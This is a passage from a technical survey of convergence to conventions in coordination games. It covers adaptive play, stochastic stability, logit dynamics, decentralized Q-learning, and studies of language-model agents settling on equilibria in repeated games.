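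Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, do not require rules to be uncoupled, so a rule can use every agent's payoffs. Time can be continuous or discrete. The rules must be deterministic, and the next profile of probabilities must depend continuously on the current one. Agents at a Nash equilibrium must also stay there.

The theorem uses a strict definition of convergence. A rule converges only if some continuous function of the strategy profile falls whenever the agents are not at an equilibrium and is constant on each connected set of equilibria. This function resembles a potential function with the sign reversed. Under this definition, there is at least one game for which no rule of this kind converges.

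The game has two agents with three options each, and its equilibria form a closed loop. No rule converges in the required sense in this game. Such a rule would carry the whole space of profiles into a narrow band around the loop, so the space would have to have the same basic shape as the band. This is impossible because the band has a hole through the middle and the space of profiles does not.

A loop of equilibria requires exact coincidences in the payoffs. Milionis and colleagues show that games without such coincidences always have a convergent rule, which is to pick one equilibrium and move straight toward it. This is hardly learning, since someone has to find the equilibrium first. They also prove that for a range of payoffs, no rule is guaranteed to converge even to approximate equilibria, assuming that agents stop at every approximate equilibrium.

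Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, argue that the obstacle to reaching equilibrium is computational. They conjecture that a rule that always led to equilibrium, and whose steps were each easy to compute, would provide a fast method for finding Nash equilibria in general. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

### What the theorems leave open for coordination

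Each of the two impossibility theorems shows that no single rule of a certain kind works in every game, but many rules could still work in every coordination game. Hart and Mas-Colell note that uncoupled rules converge in special families of games, including two-agent potential games. They explain that knowing the family can tell an agent something about the other's payoffs. For example, an agent that knows it is in a coordination game knows that the other also wants to match.

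Two agents whose best response is always to match can coordinate using a very simple uncoupled rule: agent 1 never changes its option, and agent 2 best-responds to it. They coordinate as soon as agent 2 moves, even in the doctrines and merry-go-round games. They only need to decide in advance which of them will keep its option.

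## Random errors and approximate best responses

Agents that occasionally misread a message, try an alternative or hit a software fault never settle permanently, but they can still spend nearly all their time at one convention. In the long run, which convention that is depends on how many errors it takes to move the agents away from each one, not on where play began.

### Adaptive play

Young's 1993 model, *adaptive play*, gives agents a memory of the last m rounds but lets them consult only part of it. In every round, each agent:

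1. draws K of the last m rounds at random;
2. takes the frequencies in this sample as its forecast of what the others will do;
3. plays a best response to the forecast with probability 1 − ε, choosing at random if several are equally good;
4. plays a random option with probability ε.

In *The Evolution of Conventions*, new players come from a large population each round, so the memory belongs to the society rather than to any one player.

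Suppose first that nobody makes errors, so ε is 0. For each profile, count the moves on the shortest best-response path to a strict stable outcome, and let L be the largest of these counts. Young's theorem, as Melo and Lopes (2007) state it in *Convergence of independent adaptive learners*, says that if every profile has such a path and

K ≤ m / (L + 2),

then adaptive play reaches a strict stable outcome with probability one and stays there.

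The proof finds a lucky sequence of samples that can occur from any starting point:

1. For K rounds in a row, all the agents happen to draw the same old sample. They make the same choices each time, which produces a run of K identical rounds.
2. If that profile is not a strict stable outcome, the next agent on the best-response path draws its sample from the new run and switches. The others keep drawing the old rounds that justify their current choices. After K rounds, there is a run of the next profile on the path.
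3. The agents repeat this for up to L moves. The memory must hold the old sample, the first run and one run for each move, which makes L + 2 blocks of K rounds.
4. Once the agents have played the stable outcome K times, they can all sample that run until it fills the memory. No sample can then give anyone a reason to change.

This sequence has some minimum probability from every history, so it eventually happens.

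Partial sampling helps because it lets agents respond differently to the same history. The two agents with three-round memories cycled forever because both always gave up their favourite format in the same round. After the first three rounds, agent 1 remembers XML, JSON, XML, and agent 2 remembers JSON, XML, JSON. If each agent looks at only one of these rounds, chosen at random, and copies the format it finds, they match in the next round with probability 4/9. The theorem covers these agents, since L is 1 and K is a third of m. It also covers the doctrines and merry-go-round games, where fictitious play fails, because one best response is enough to coordinate in either.

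The limit on K is stricter than two-option coordination games require. *Minimally incomplete sampling and convergence of adaptive play in 2×2 games* (Holdahl and van den Nouweland, 2024) proves that two agents with two options will establish a convention if they leave any part of the memory out of their samples. Agents also do not have to best-respond exactly. Khan (2021) proves that conventions form in weakly acyclic games under a wider class of "responsive" rules, including one where agents best-respond to the most optimistic belief their sample allows.

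Weak acyclicity is common among games in general. Johnston, Savery and colleagues show in *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) that in almost every large generic game with a stable outcome, best responses can lead from any unstable profile to every stable one. Games about conventions, however, have more structure than a typical game and can fail the condition, as the twelve-agent example showed.

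### Counting errors

If ε is positive, the agents can reach any state from any other. The share of time they spend in each state then approaches a fixed value, whatever the starting point. A state is *stochastically stable* if its share does not approach zero as ε does.

In *Computational Game Theory*, Dán (2025) illustrates the idea with two players choosing typewriter keyboards. Each gets 5 if both choose D, 4 if both choose Q, and 0 if they differ. They remember four rounds and sample two of them.

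- Suppose all the remembered choices are Q. If one player chooses D by mistake, the other may draw a sample of one D and one Q. It then expects 2.5 from D and 2 from Q, so it chooses D. It can draw that error again in later rounds, while the first player starts sampling the second player's new choices. A single error can therefore lead to all-D.
- Suppose all the remembered choices are D. A sample with one Q still favours D, so it takes two errors to make anyone switch deliberately.

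The agents therefore leave all-Q at a rate proportional to ε and all-D at a rate proportional to ε². As errors become rarer, stays at all-D grow longer relative to stays at all-Q, so only all-D is stochastically stable.

With more than two conventions, Young's method first counts the fewest errors needed to move from each convention to every other. For each convention, it then finds the set of transitions that leads there from all the others, directly or in stages, with the fewest errors in total. The conventions with the lowest total are the stochastically stable ones.

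For two options, the result follows from the adoption thresholds. If q is the threshold for X, errors must make up more than a share q of a sample to move an agent from Y to X, and more than 1 − q to move it back. With large enough samples, establishing X takes fewer errors than dislodging it exactly when q is below 1/2, that is, when X is risk-dominant. In games with more options, the stochastically stable convention need not be the risk-dominant one.

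The result also depends on how agents sample. *Nash equilibrium selection by convention* (Bokrantz, 2010) describes a variant by Hurkens in which an agent can draw the same past round more than once. In the keyboard game, a player could then draw a single mistaken Q twice and switch to Q. One error would be enough to move play from either convention to the other, so both would be stochastically stable.

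### When the worse convention wins

Kandori, Mailath and Rob published a similar model in 1993, in which N workers are matched in pairs. Each period has a learning phase, when workers move towards the better option given what everyone did in the previous period, and an experimentation phase, when each worker independently switches with probability ε.

Mailath applies it to workers choosing between high and low effort. High effort pays 5 if a worker's partner also chooses it and 0 otherwise. Low effort always pays 3. High effort is therefore better only if more than 60% of the workers choose it. Upsetting the high-effort convention takes errors by more than 40% of the workers at the same time, while upsetting the low-effort convention takes errors by more than 60%. As errors become rare, the workers spend almost all their time at low effort, although they would all earn more if everyone chose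 high effort.

A protocol has the same weakness if it works very well among partners who have it but fails completely with those who don't, and the alternative is a plain format that everyone can read.

High effort is harder to sustain in larger teams. Suppose it yields V only if everyone in a team of n chooses it. When half the population chooses high effort, a worker's n − 1 teammates all do so with probability (1/2)ⁿ⁻¹. High effort is then the easier convention to sustain only if V exceeds 3 × 2ⁿ⁻¹, which is 6 for pairs and 48 for teams of five.

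### Logit choice

In both models, an agent is as likely to make a disastrous mistake as a trivial one. Under *logit choice*, costly mistakes are rarer. A revising agent picks option x with probability proportional to

e^(βuᵢ(x)),

where uᵢ(x) is its payoff from x given the others' current choices and β is its *precision*. At β = 0 it picks uniformly at random, and as β grows it approaches exact best response.

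If the game has an exact potential P and agents revise one at a time in random order, the long-run share of time at profile s is proportional to e^(βP(s)). To see this, take two profiles s and t that differ only in agent i's choice. Agent i has the same chance of revising at both, and its choice probabilities have the same denominator, because the denominator depends only on the others' choices. The chance of moving from s to t is therefore e^(β(uᵢ(t) − uᵢ(s))) times the chance of moving back. By the definition of an exact potential, this factor equals e^(β(P(t) − P(s))).

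If time shares are proportional to e^(βP), the agents move from s to t exactly as often as from t to s. This holds for every such pair, so the shares do not change. No other shares stay constant, since logit agents can get from any profile to any other.

As β grows, the profiles with the highest potential take up all the time. Konishi and colleagues credit this result to Blume (1993).

Suppose two agents each get 3 for matching on X, 2 for matching on Y and 0 otherwise. The potential takes the same values. At β = 2, the weights are e⁶ ≈ 403.4 for all-X, e⁴ ≈ 54.6 for all-Y and 1 for each of the two mismatches. Dividing each weight by their total of about 460 gives the shares in the fourth row:

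| Precision β | Both on X | Both on Y | Mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 48.7% | 29.5% | 21.7% |
| 1 | 68.1% | 25.1% | 6.8% |
| 2 | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.4% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.7% | under 0.001% |

At β = 2, the agents take about 112 revisions on average to get from all-Y to all-X, and about 817 to get back.

The effort game gives the same numbers, but workers spend less time at the better convention, high effort. A worker loses 2 by switching away from high effort while its partner stays there, and 3 by switching away from low effort, so the potential is 2 at high effort, 3 at low effort and 0 at a mismatch. Two workers with a precision of 2 are both at low effort 87.7% of the time and both at high effort 11.9% of the time.

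Errors can also free agents from a bad split. To escape, the three agents stuck at (JSON, JSON, XML) needed one of the JSON agents to accept a loss of 0.5. With logit choice at β = 2, a JSON agent does this in about 27% of its revisions at the split. The three agents then spend about 80% of their time at all-XML and 11% at the split.

On some networks, however, a split is stochastically stable. For the four agents in a line, the split (X, X, Y, Y) has the same potential as all-X and all-Y. When precision is high, the agents spend about a third of their time in each of these three states.

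These shares assume that agents revise one at a time. If the two agents with payoffs of 3 and 2 both revise in every round, their choices again form two separate chains. At β = 2, each chain is on X about 88% of the time. Because the chains are independent, the agents are mismatched about 21% of the time, compared with 0.4% when they revise one at a time.

### How long agents take to change conventions

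The long-run shares matter only if agents interact for long enough to reach them. Suppose 100 workers at high effort all best-respond in each period, and each then errs with probability 1%. The group moves to low effort only if at least 41 err in the same period. The probability of that is about 10⁻⁵⁴, so the convention they start with is permanent for practical purposes.

In 1993, Glenn Ellison showed that agents who interact locally can switch much faster. Suppose 100 agents form a ring with two-way links, and matches are again worth 3 on X and 2 on Y. All start on Y and revise one at a time in random order. After one agent chooses X by mistake, each of its neighbours sees one X and one Y, and prefers X. The chance that a neighbour revises before the first agent does is 2/3. If one does, the two agents on X each have a neighbour on X, so both keep choosing it. Their block then grows in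 both directions unless there are further errors, so a single error can move a ring of any length to X.

Montanari and Saberi (2008), in *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games and Ising Models*, work out how the wait depends on the network. With logit choice at high precision, the time to reach the risk-dominant convention grows roughly as

e^(βΔ),

where Δ is the largest fall in potential that the agents cannot avoid on the way, starting from the worst profile.

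Suppose each agent's payoff is its average over its neighbours. On the ring, the first agent to switch lowers the potential by 2, and each later switch by an agent next to one that has switched raises it, so the barrier Δ is 2 for a ring of any size. If 100 agents are all linked to one another, the potential falls by about 40 in total as the first 40 switch, and then rises, so the barrier is about 40. At β = 2, e^(βΔ) is about 55 for the ring and about 10³⁵ for the fully linked group.

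At these payoffs, a block of X users on a square grid without errors stops growing once it forms a rectangle. But a single error next to one side of the rectangle gives the adjacent agents a second neighbour on X, so they switch, and the whole side can then advance by a row. Errors also erode blocks, but once a block exceeds a certain size, which does not depend on the size of the grid, it tends to grow. Physicists call this process *nucleation*.

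Ellison compared fully linked groups with rings and concluded that history determines the outcome when everyone interacts with everyone, while errors can determine it when agents have few neighbours. Montanari and Saberi show that the outcome depends on whether the network has regions with few links to the outside, not on how many neighbours each agent has. A typical random network where each agent has the same number of neighbours has no such regions, so a small group of X users always faces many Y users. The wait for X to spread then grows exponentially with the size of the population unless X has a large enough advantage. With payoffs of 3 and 2, it is already exponential when each agent has three neighbours.

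Their results for *small-world* networks, which add random long-distance links to a grid, fall between these cases. If long links are common, the wait is again exponential. If they are rare, X spreads easily at first but slows at the end, when small, highly connected groups resist adopting it.

### Faster change with more errors

Errors must be rare for stochastic stability to single out one convention, but rare errors also make the wait long. Somewhat noisier agents can switch quickly even in a large, fully linked group. Suppose they all revise in each round using logit choice, with payoffs averaged over their partners. If a share x of the population uses X, the next share is approximately

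1 / (1 + e^(−β(5x − 2))).

At β = 2, a population that starts on Y stalls with about 2% on X. At β = 1, the shares on X over the first six rounds are 12%, 20%, 27%, 34%, 42% and 53%, and X goes on to reach about 94%. When the precision β is below about 1.38, there is no resting point near all-Y, so the population no longer stalls there. The lower precision that speeds the switch also leaves about 6% of the agents on the wrong option at any moment. Gabriel Kreindler and Peyton Young studied fast selection between conventions in 2013, and the rapid spread of innovations through social networks in 2014.

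The order of the limits can also change the prediction. Stochastic stability fixes the number of agents and lets errors become rare. One can instead fix the error rate and let the population grow. *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics* gives examples of three-option games on grids where the two approaches favour different outcomes. For a large population with a known error rate, the second approach seems more relevant.

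### Agents that misjudge their payoffs

Some agents depart from best response in a consistent way, for example by overestimating how much they lose by switching or by undervaluing a particular partner. Such an agent plays exact best responses in a game slightly different from the real one. If the real game is an exact potential game, the game the agent perceives is close to one.

*Dynamics in Near-Potential Games* (Candogan, Ozdaglar and Parrilo, 2011) measures how close two games are by comparing the gain from each possible switch by a single agent in one game with the gain from the same switch in the other. The largest difference between these gains is the *maximum pairwise difference*. Adding a constant to every payoff doesn't change it.

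Suppose a game has h profiles and a maximum pairwise difference of at most δ from some potential game. If agents improve one at a time in random order, then with probability one they eventually reach a point after which no agent can ever gain more than

δh

by switching. The proof is short. Agents who never stop must return to earlier profiles, so any improvement they keep making belongs to a loop of at most h steps. In the potential game, the gains and losses around this loop add up to zero. Each step's gain differs by at most δ between the games, so the gains in the actual game add up to at most δh. None of them is negative, so no single one can exceed δh.

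When agents misjudge their gains, the theorem bounds the gains they perceive. If they misjudge each gain by at most δ, the true gains are at most δ(h + 1).

In the version of the earlier one-way ring where bonuses are 0.05 and matches are worth 2 with the agent behind and 1.9 with the agent ahead, the three agents never settle. Each of the six steps in their cycle gains 0.05, for a total of 0.3, whereas in a potential game the gains would sum to 0. The nearest potential game is therefore at least 0.05 away, and one exists at exactly that distance. With eight profiles, by the theorem, no agent can end up with more than 0.4 to gain, and in fact none ever has more than 0.05. But the agents still keep changing partners, with one always left out. In the original ring, with bonuses of 1 and purely one-way influence, δ is 1 and the bound is 8, which is uninformative because no payoff exceeds 2.

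The bound also weakens quickly as groups grow. Twenty agents with two options have about a million profiles, so even a δ of 0.001 gives a bound of about 1,049. Candogan and colleagues show that standard convex optimisation methods can find the nearest potential game, but the calculation involves every profile.

Small misjudgements may do no harm. If every switch would change the agent's true payoff by more than δ, an agent who misjudges that change by at most δ can still tell whether switching is an improvement. Every perceived improvement then raises the true potential, and the agents stop at a true stable outcome.

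Without a nearby potential game, a tiny change in payoffs can have large effects. Candogan and colleagues give a two-agent game with one stable outcome, where agent 1 gets a very small positive payoff. If that payoff becomes slightly negative, the agents cycle through all four profiles. In one of these profiles, agent 2 can raise its payoff by 2 by switching.

### Large errors and errors that lean one way

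If agents are noisy enough, no convention forms. Suppose a large, fully linked population chooses between two equally good options, a match is worth 1, and payoffs are again averages over partners. Below a precision of 2, the logit formula has only one resting point, with half the agents on each option, so a population that starts on a single convention drifts to an even split. At a precision of 3, a convention can last, with about 93% of agents following it.

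Errors that favour one option can reverse the long-run result. Suppose the two agents with payoffs of 3 and 2 choose as if Y were worth an extra 1. This bias adds 1 to the potential for each agent choosing Y, so the potential becomes 3 at all-X, 4 at all-Y and 1 at each mismatch. At β = 2, the agents now spend 87.7% of their time on Y, the worse option, and 11.9% on X. Any bias above 0.5 makes all-Y more likely than all-X. Experiments have measured such biases in language models.

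In the extreme case, agents make errors in only one direction. If they sometimes choose Y by mistake but never X, they can leave all-X but not all-Y, so they eventually settle on Y permanently, no matter how much better X is. A milder bias arises when agents mostly make errors that would benefit them. *Positive feedback in coordination games* (2017) finds that such "intentional" errors can lead to a different convention than errors that are equally likely in every direction.

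Error rates may also vary with circumstances. In the effort game with 100 workers, it takes 41 errors to leave high effort and 61 to leave low effort. If workers experiment less when things are going well, with probability ε² at high effort and ε at low effort, the probability of leaving high effort is of order ε⁸², compared with ε⁶¹ for leaving low effort, so high effort becomes the stochastically stable convention.

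These counts assume that errors are independent. If the 100 agents share software with a fault that makes them all err together in 1% of periods, they leave any convention after about 100 periods on average.

Finally, agents can differ in how noisy they are. *Heterogeneous Noise and Stable Miscoordination* (2023) shows that coordination can fail permanently when some agents base their choices on much smaller samples than others. For example, suppose members of two large groups meet in pairs. A match on JSON is worth 3 to group 1 and 1 to group 2, and a match on XML is worth the reverse. In each group, half the agents observe one member of the other group and copy it, while the other half observe a very large sample and best-respond.

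Suppose two thirds of group 1 and one third of group 2 use JSON. The well-informed half of group 1 prefers JSON because more than a quarter of group 2 uses it. One third of the copiers in group 1 also see JSON, so two thirds of the group continue to use it. By the same reasoning, two thirds of group 2 continue to use XML. Small disturbances die out, and the two groups use different formats in five ninths of their meetings. If everyone had a very large sample, this mixture would not last. All of group 1 would switch to JSON and all of group 2 to XML, and each group would then want to change to the other's format.

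## Which guarantees cover reinforcement learners and language-model agents

The agents in the convergence theorems follow an explicit rule. Most of them know their own payoffs, see what the others choose, and pick an exact or nearly exact best response. AI agents usually differ in at least one of these respects. A *reinforcement learner* adjusts its behaviour by trial and error, using the rewards it receives. A language-model agent usually keeps the same parameters and adapts only to the text in its prompt, which may include a history of earlier rounds.

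| Usual assumption | Reinforcement learner | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| The agent knows what each option would pay | Estimates this from rewards | Knows this only if the prompt states it |
| It sees the others' choices | May see only its own rewards | Sees whatever the prompt includes |
| It picks a best response | Can do so once its estimates are accurate, but must keep experimenting | Samples its answer and may pursue a different goal |
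| The game stays the same | Its actions may change the state of its surroundings, and so its later payoffs | A new prompt, task or model version may change the game |
| The schedule gives single moves a chance | Several agents may revise at once | Several agents may answer at once |

Reinforcement learners do not need the first two assumptions, provided that the other agents keep their strategies fixed for long enough to be learned. For language models, there are theorems about idealised agents and measurements of real ones, but the two overlap only a little.

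### Learning while the others hold still

*Q-learning* is a standard method of reinforcement learning. The agent keeps a score for each option, called a Q-value, which estimates the total reward that will follow from choosing it. When the agent only chooses a format and the choice has no later consequences, the Q-value is an average of the payoffs that format has produced. The agent usually picks the option with the highest score and occasionally tries another.

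Q-learning works for a single learner in a stable environment. When everyone learns at once, an agent's scores partly reflect how its partners used to behave. Arslan and Yüksel (2015), in *Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games*, note that Q-learners can keep oscillating in Shapley's variant of rock-paper-scissors. With two agents, Q-learning behaves much like a noisy form of fictitious play, which fails in some coordination games, such as the doctrines game. Arslan and Yüksel therefore saw little prospect of proving that ordinary Q-learning converges in every weakly acyclic game, even with two agents.

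They changed the algorithm so that all the agents hold still at the same time. It applies to *stochastic games*, in which payoffs depend on a state, such as the length of a queue, that changes in response to what the agents do. A *policy* assigns an option to each state. Each agent sees the state and its own payoffs, and does not need to know that other agents exist. It repeats these steps:

1. It fixes a baseline policy for a period called an exploration phase. At each moment it follows this policy with probability 1 − ρ and otherwise picks an option at random.
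2. It updates its Q-values from the payoffs it receives.
3. At the end of the phase, it lists every policy that its Q-values place within a tolerance δ of the best in every state.
4. If its baseline policy is on the list, it keeps it. If not, it still keeps it with probability λ, which is its inertia, and otherwise switches to a random policy on the list.
5. It resets its Q-values and starts the next phase.

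During a phase, no agent changes its baseline, so each faces an ordinary single-agent learning problem and will probably solve it if the phase is long enough. Between phases, the learners then almost always revise their baselines in the same way as agents who know their best responses and revise with inertia. Such agents settle with probability one in any game that is weakly acyclic under best response.

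Arslan and Yüksel prove a slightly weaker version of this guarantee for the learners. For any ε above zero, if all phases are long enough, then from some point on the baseline policies form an equilibrium with probability at least 1 − ε in every phase. If the phases also lengthen fast enough, the baselines settle permanently with probability one. The agents must be able to get from any state to any other by some sequence of actions, and ρ and δ must be positive but small.

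Suppose two agents choose between JSON and XML, a match is worth 1, each phase lasts 200 rounds, and ρ is 0.1. An agent whose partner's baseline is XML earns 0.95 per round on average from XML and 0.05 from JSON. It tries the format that isn't its baseline about ten times per phase, which is nearly always enough to learn which format earns more. If the agents start mismatched and λ is 0.5, their baselines match after two phases on average, or 400 rounds. Agents who could see each other's choices and had the same inertia would take two rounds on average. The learners never stop experimenting, so even with matching baselines they use different formats in 9.5% of rounds.

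The theorem covers coordination on networks with symmetric links, and all games with two options and strategic complementarity, even when influence is one-sided. It does not cover the twelve-agent game in which three agents can keep changing their choices in response to one another forever. It also guarantees only a stable outcome, in which agents may be split between conventions.

The tolerance δ must be smaller than the smallest non-zero difference between two options' true Q-values, across all agents, states and policies of the other agents. In the example this difference is close to 1, but δ is hard to set in general because an agent that doesn't know its payoffs cannot check the difference.

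Some games are weakly acyclic only if agents may take improvements that are not best responses, and a second version of the algorithm covers these games. In each phase, an agent compares its baseline with one randomly chosen alternative and may switch if the alternative looks better. The agent can therefore leave a cycle of best responses by taking a smaller improvement, but it must keep two sets of Q-values.

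### Regret and payoff-based rules

Simpler rules are enough if the game has no changing state. An agent's *regret* for an option is how much more it would have earned by using that option throughout. In 2007, Jason Marden, Gürdal Arslan and Jeff Shamma modified regret-based rules so that older rounds count for less and agents have inertia, meaning they sometimes repeat their last choice instead of revising it. They proved that play converges to a pure Nash equilibrium with probability one in any weakly acyclic game.

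Both changes help agents settle on a convention. Fading memory prevents the ever-longer disagreements of the doctrines game, and inertia stops agents with short memories from endlessly switching formats at the same time.

To calculate regret, an agent has to know what payoffs its unused options would have given. In 2009, Marden, Peyton Young, Arslan and Shamma removed this requirement with rules in which an agent keeps a baseline option, occasionally tries another, and compares the payoffs it actually receives. After enough rounds, the agents are at a stable outcome at any given time with a probability that the designer can make arbitrarily close to one. One of the rules allows for noisy payoffs. *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Weakly-Acyclic Games with Noisy Utility Measurements* (2025) also addresses noisy payoffs, in weakly acyclic games with positive payoffs.

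### Phases that don't line up, and gradual updates

In Arslan and Yüksel's algorithm, all agents begin and end their exploration phases together, so they must agree on a timetable, which agents from different companies may not have. *Unsynchronized Decentralized Q-Learning* (Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel, 2023) lets each agent choose its own phases, so its partners may switch policies while it is still learning about them.

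The main change is that agents give each new payoff a constant weight when they average their payoffs. In the original algorithm, each new payoff in a phase counts for less than the one before. Suppose an agent has matched its partner on JSON 100 times, and then the partner moves to XML. With a plain average, the agent needs another 100 failed attempts before its score for JSON falls from 1 to a half. With a constant weight of 0.1, the score is below a half after seven failures. Constant weights let agents discard outdated evidence, and inertia gives them long periods without switches in which to learn.

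With suitable settings, the agents are again at equilibrium with a probability as high as desired. The phases must still be long, and the longest can be at most a fixed multiple of the shortest. Otherwise, an agent that revises very often could keep disrupting the learning of one that revises rarely.

Martucci, Meylahn and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA*, bring the algorithm closer to common practice in two ways. First, after each phase, the agents move the Q-values they act on only part of the way towards the newly learned ones. Second, the agents evaluate a policy as they will actually follow it, including their random exploratory choices, as in SARSA, the method the paper adapts.

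These agents also reach equilibrium in weakly acyclic games, and long enough phases make the probability of this as high as desired. The proof replaces each best-response step with a run of phases. If one agent keeps updating while the others keep their policies through inertia, its acting values approach the correct ones until it switches policy. Since inertia is random, such a run has some minimum chance of occurring. The rate of experimentation no longer has to be small, but "equilibrium" now means that no agent could do better with another policy that includes the same amount of experimentation.

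The speed of updating can change which equilibrium the agents reach, though not which outcomes are equilibria. Martucci and colleagues show this in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where agents remember only whether both cooperated in the last round. Slower updates make cooperation more likely for some payoffs and defection more likely for others, depending on the gaps between the Q-values of competing actions.

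The same mechanism can select a convention. Suppose matches are worth 3 on X and 2 on Y, agent 1 uses X, agent 2 uses Y, and each agent initially values its own option 1 higher than the other. Ignoring experiments, agent 1's preference for X moves from 1 towards −2, while agent 2's preference for Y moves from 1 towards −3. If both move a tenth of the remaining way after each phase, agent 2 switches to X after three phases, one phase before agent 1 would have switched to Y, so they settle on X. If they instead adopted the new values in full and revised with equal inertia, they would be equally likely to settle on X or Y.

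All these results concern algorithms that researchers designed to make convergence provable. Many practical systems learn by gradient methods, which repeatedly make small changes in whatever direction currently improves performance. *Agentic Markets* (2025) gives an example of a game in which gradient-based learners fail to reach the only strict equilibrium from some starting points.

### A theorem about agents that sample from their beliefs

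There is no direct proof that language-model agents settle on a shared convention, because nobody has written down the rule by which a language model plays a game. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) proves a theorem about an idealised agent and argues that language models resemble it.

In Kang's model, the agents play the same game repeatedly, see every action, and value later payoffs less than earlier ones. A strategy is a rule that assigns a choice, possibly a random one, to every history of play. Each agent has a finite list of strategies that the others might be using, with a probability for each, and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. It then draws one strategy according to its current probabilities and plays a best response to it. Kang models agents this way because several studies suggest that language models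 act more like samplers than maximisers of expected payoff.

Sampling has a cost, but it shrinks as the agent becomes more certain. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities on the list, two independent draws differ with probability

D = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …).

When payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the agent expects to lose at most D compared with maximising. For example, an agent might be 90% sure that its partner will use JSON forever, and otherwise expect XML forever. It expects to earn 0.9 per round if it chooses JSON, and 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 if it samples. The loss of 0.08 is within the bound of 0.18.

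The theorem requires the agents' beliefs to contain a *grain of truth*, meaning they never give zero probability to something that can happen. For agents that sample, the list must include the strategy the others are using. As play continues, their beliefs must also concentrate on strategies that lead to the same choice of reply as the true one.

A further assumption restricts the payoffs. An agent's minmax payoff is the most it can get when the others randomise to keep its payoff as low as possible. At least one agent must be able to get at least its minmax payoff by committing to one option, even if the others best-respond in the way that is worst for it. In a two-format game where a match is worth 1 and a mismatch 0, the minmax payoff is 1/2 and committing yields 1, so the game qualifies. In matching pennies with payoffs of 1 and 0, the minmax payoff is also 1/2, but committing yields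 0 for both agents, so the game does not qualify.

Under these assumptions, if the agents also carry out the plans they select, then with probability one play eventually stays close to an approximate Nash equilibrium of the rest of the repeated game. This last condition is needed because an agent that drew a new strategy every round might never follow a plan through. The theorem doesn't specify which equilibrium the agents approach or how long they take. Alternating between JSON and XML is one possible equilibrium, since neither agent can gain by breaking the pattern.

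### What rules out the cycles of fictitious play

The payoff restriction allows the doctrines game, where a group that commits to one position can expect the other group to copy it, which yields the highest payoff in the game. The grain-of-truth condition, not the payoff restriction, rules out the endless squabbles.

An agent that uses fictitious play assumes fixed probabilities, so it assigns zero probability to the pattern of ever-longer squabbles that the other group follows. Kang explains that the agent should learn about the other's whole strategy, including how it reacts to what it sees. That strategy can stay the same even while the other agent's choices and beliefs change.

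Having a grain of truth is a demanding requirement because agent 1 must give some weight to what agent 2 will really do, which depends on what agent 2 believes about agent 1. For example, if two mismatched agents have been swapping formats and each comes to believe that the other will always swap, each expects the other to switch to the format it is using now. Both therefore keep their current formats, and both predictions are wrong. John Nachbar proved in 1997 that agents cannot in general learn to predict one another and also best-respond after every possible history. Kang avoids this obstacle by requiring accurate predictions only along the path that play actually takes, but agents from different developers may still not include each other's strategies among those they consider possible.

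### Reasoning one step ahead

Agents that only want to match their partners in the current round don't need to plan for the rest of the game. Kang also analyses *social chain of thought*, a prompting method in which the model first predicts the other agent's next action and then chooses its reply. If all agents follow this method deterministically and their predictions become accurate, their choices in each round form a Nash equilibrium of the one-round game from some round on. A version in which agents sample from their beliefs reaches approximate equilibria.

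For two agents choosing a message format, the deterministic result means that they eventually match each other in every round. They could still use JSON in odd rounds and XML in even ones, which would not be a shared convention in the sense used here because they never settle on one format.

### Qwen in five repeated games

Kang tested these ideas on pairs of agents running the same model, Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open reasoning model. The agents played battle of the sexes (in which both players want to choose the same option but prefer different ones), the prisoner's dilemma, and one game each about sales promotions, helping someone who may not work, and selling goods of uncertain quality. Each run lasted at least 200 rounds, then continued with probability 0.75 after every round. Kang ran each setting 20 times.

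Each agent used one of three procedures. In the first, the model named its action directly, with its reasoning mode off. In the second, it predicted the other agent's action before choosing its own. In the third, it picked a label for the other agent's strategy from a short list, and a program simulated possible replies and selected the best one.

Kang scored rounds 190 to 200 in two ways. The looser score counts any action pair that is a one-round equilibrium or belongs to a particular cooperative pattern. The stricter score counts only the cooperative pattern. Kang described that pattern in the prompt and told the agents to expect it. The table gives the range across the five games.

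| Score | Direct choice | Predict, then act | Sampled best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any equilibrium, payoffs stated | 100% in four games, 0% in one | 100% | 100% |
| Cooperative pattern, payoffs stated | 0% | 0% | 99.5–100% |
| Any equilibrium, payoffs learned from noisy rewards | 69.1–100% | 60–100% | 90.5–100% |
| Cooperative pattern, payoffs learned from noisy rewards | 0–10% | 0–15% | 72.7–79.1% |

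Of these games, battle of the sexes is the closest to a choice between conventions. The agents matched in every scored round under every procedure, whether or not they knew the payoffs. This is encouraging, although two copies of one model may match more easily than two different models. The looser score is also easy to meet in some games. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, both mutual cooperation and mutual defection meet it.

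The high scores in the last column are weaker evidence about language models than they appear. The program, not the model, calculated the best response, and Kang chose the lists to satisfy the theorem's assumptions. The experiment therefore tests whether the procedure works when those assumptions hold. The first two columns are better evidence about the model, which usually found an equilibrium but hardly ever kept to a pattern that depended on planning ahead.

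### When the prompt changes the goal

A language model can best-respond if instructed to. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, had agents running Gemini Pro play a game in which they bid for shares of a resource and another in which firms choose how much to produce. When each agent was prompted to maximise its payoff in the current round only, the agents best-responded and converged to the Nash equilibrium, apart from small random deviations.

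Agents prompted to maximise their total payoff over many rounds changed their actions slowly, and the result depended on where they started. When the prompt did not mention the number of rounds, the agents seemed to switch at random between short-term and long-term play, so the outcome was unstable and depended on the model.

A further prompt led the agents to cooperate in the bidding game by lowering their bids, and they approached the outcome with the highest total payoff. For example, suppose two agents each value the whole resource at 2. At the Nash equilibrium, both bid 0.5, get half the resource and each end with a payoff of 0.5. If both bid 0.1, they still get half each but end with 0.9.

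Yao and colleagues told language-model agents in the prompt that everyone would gain if all the bids fell together, and advised them to bid below the Nash level, match low bids and punish high ones. The experiment shows that agents can follow such advice, but it is much weaker evidence for the paper's conclusion that language-model agents tend to cooperate when they have the opportunity. In larger groups, the agents approached the best joint outcome only if they could see one another's individual actions.

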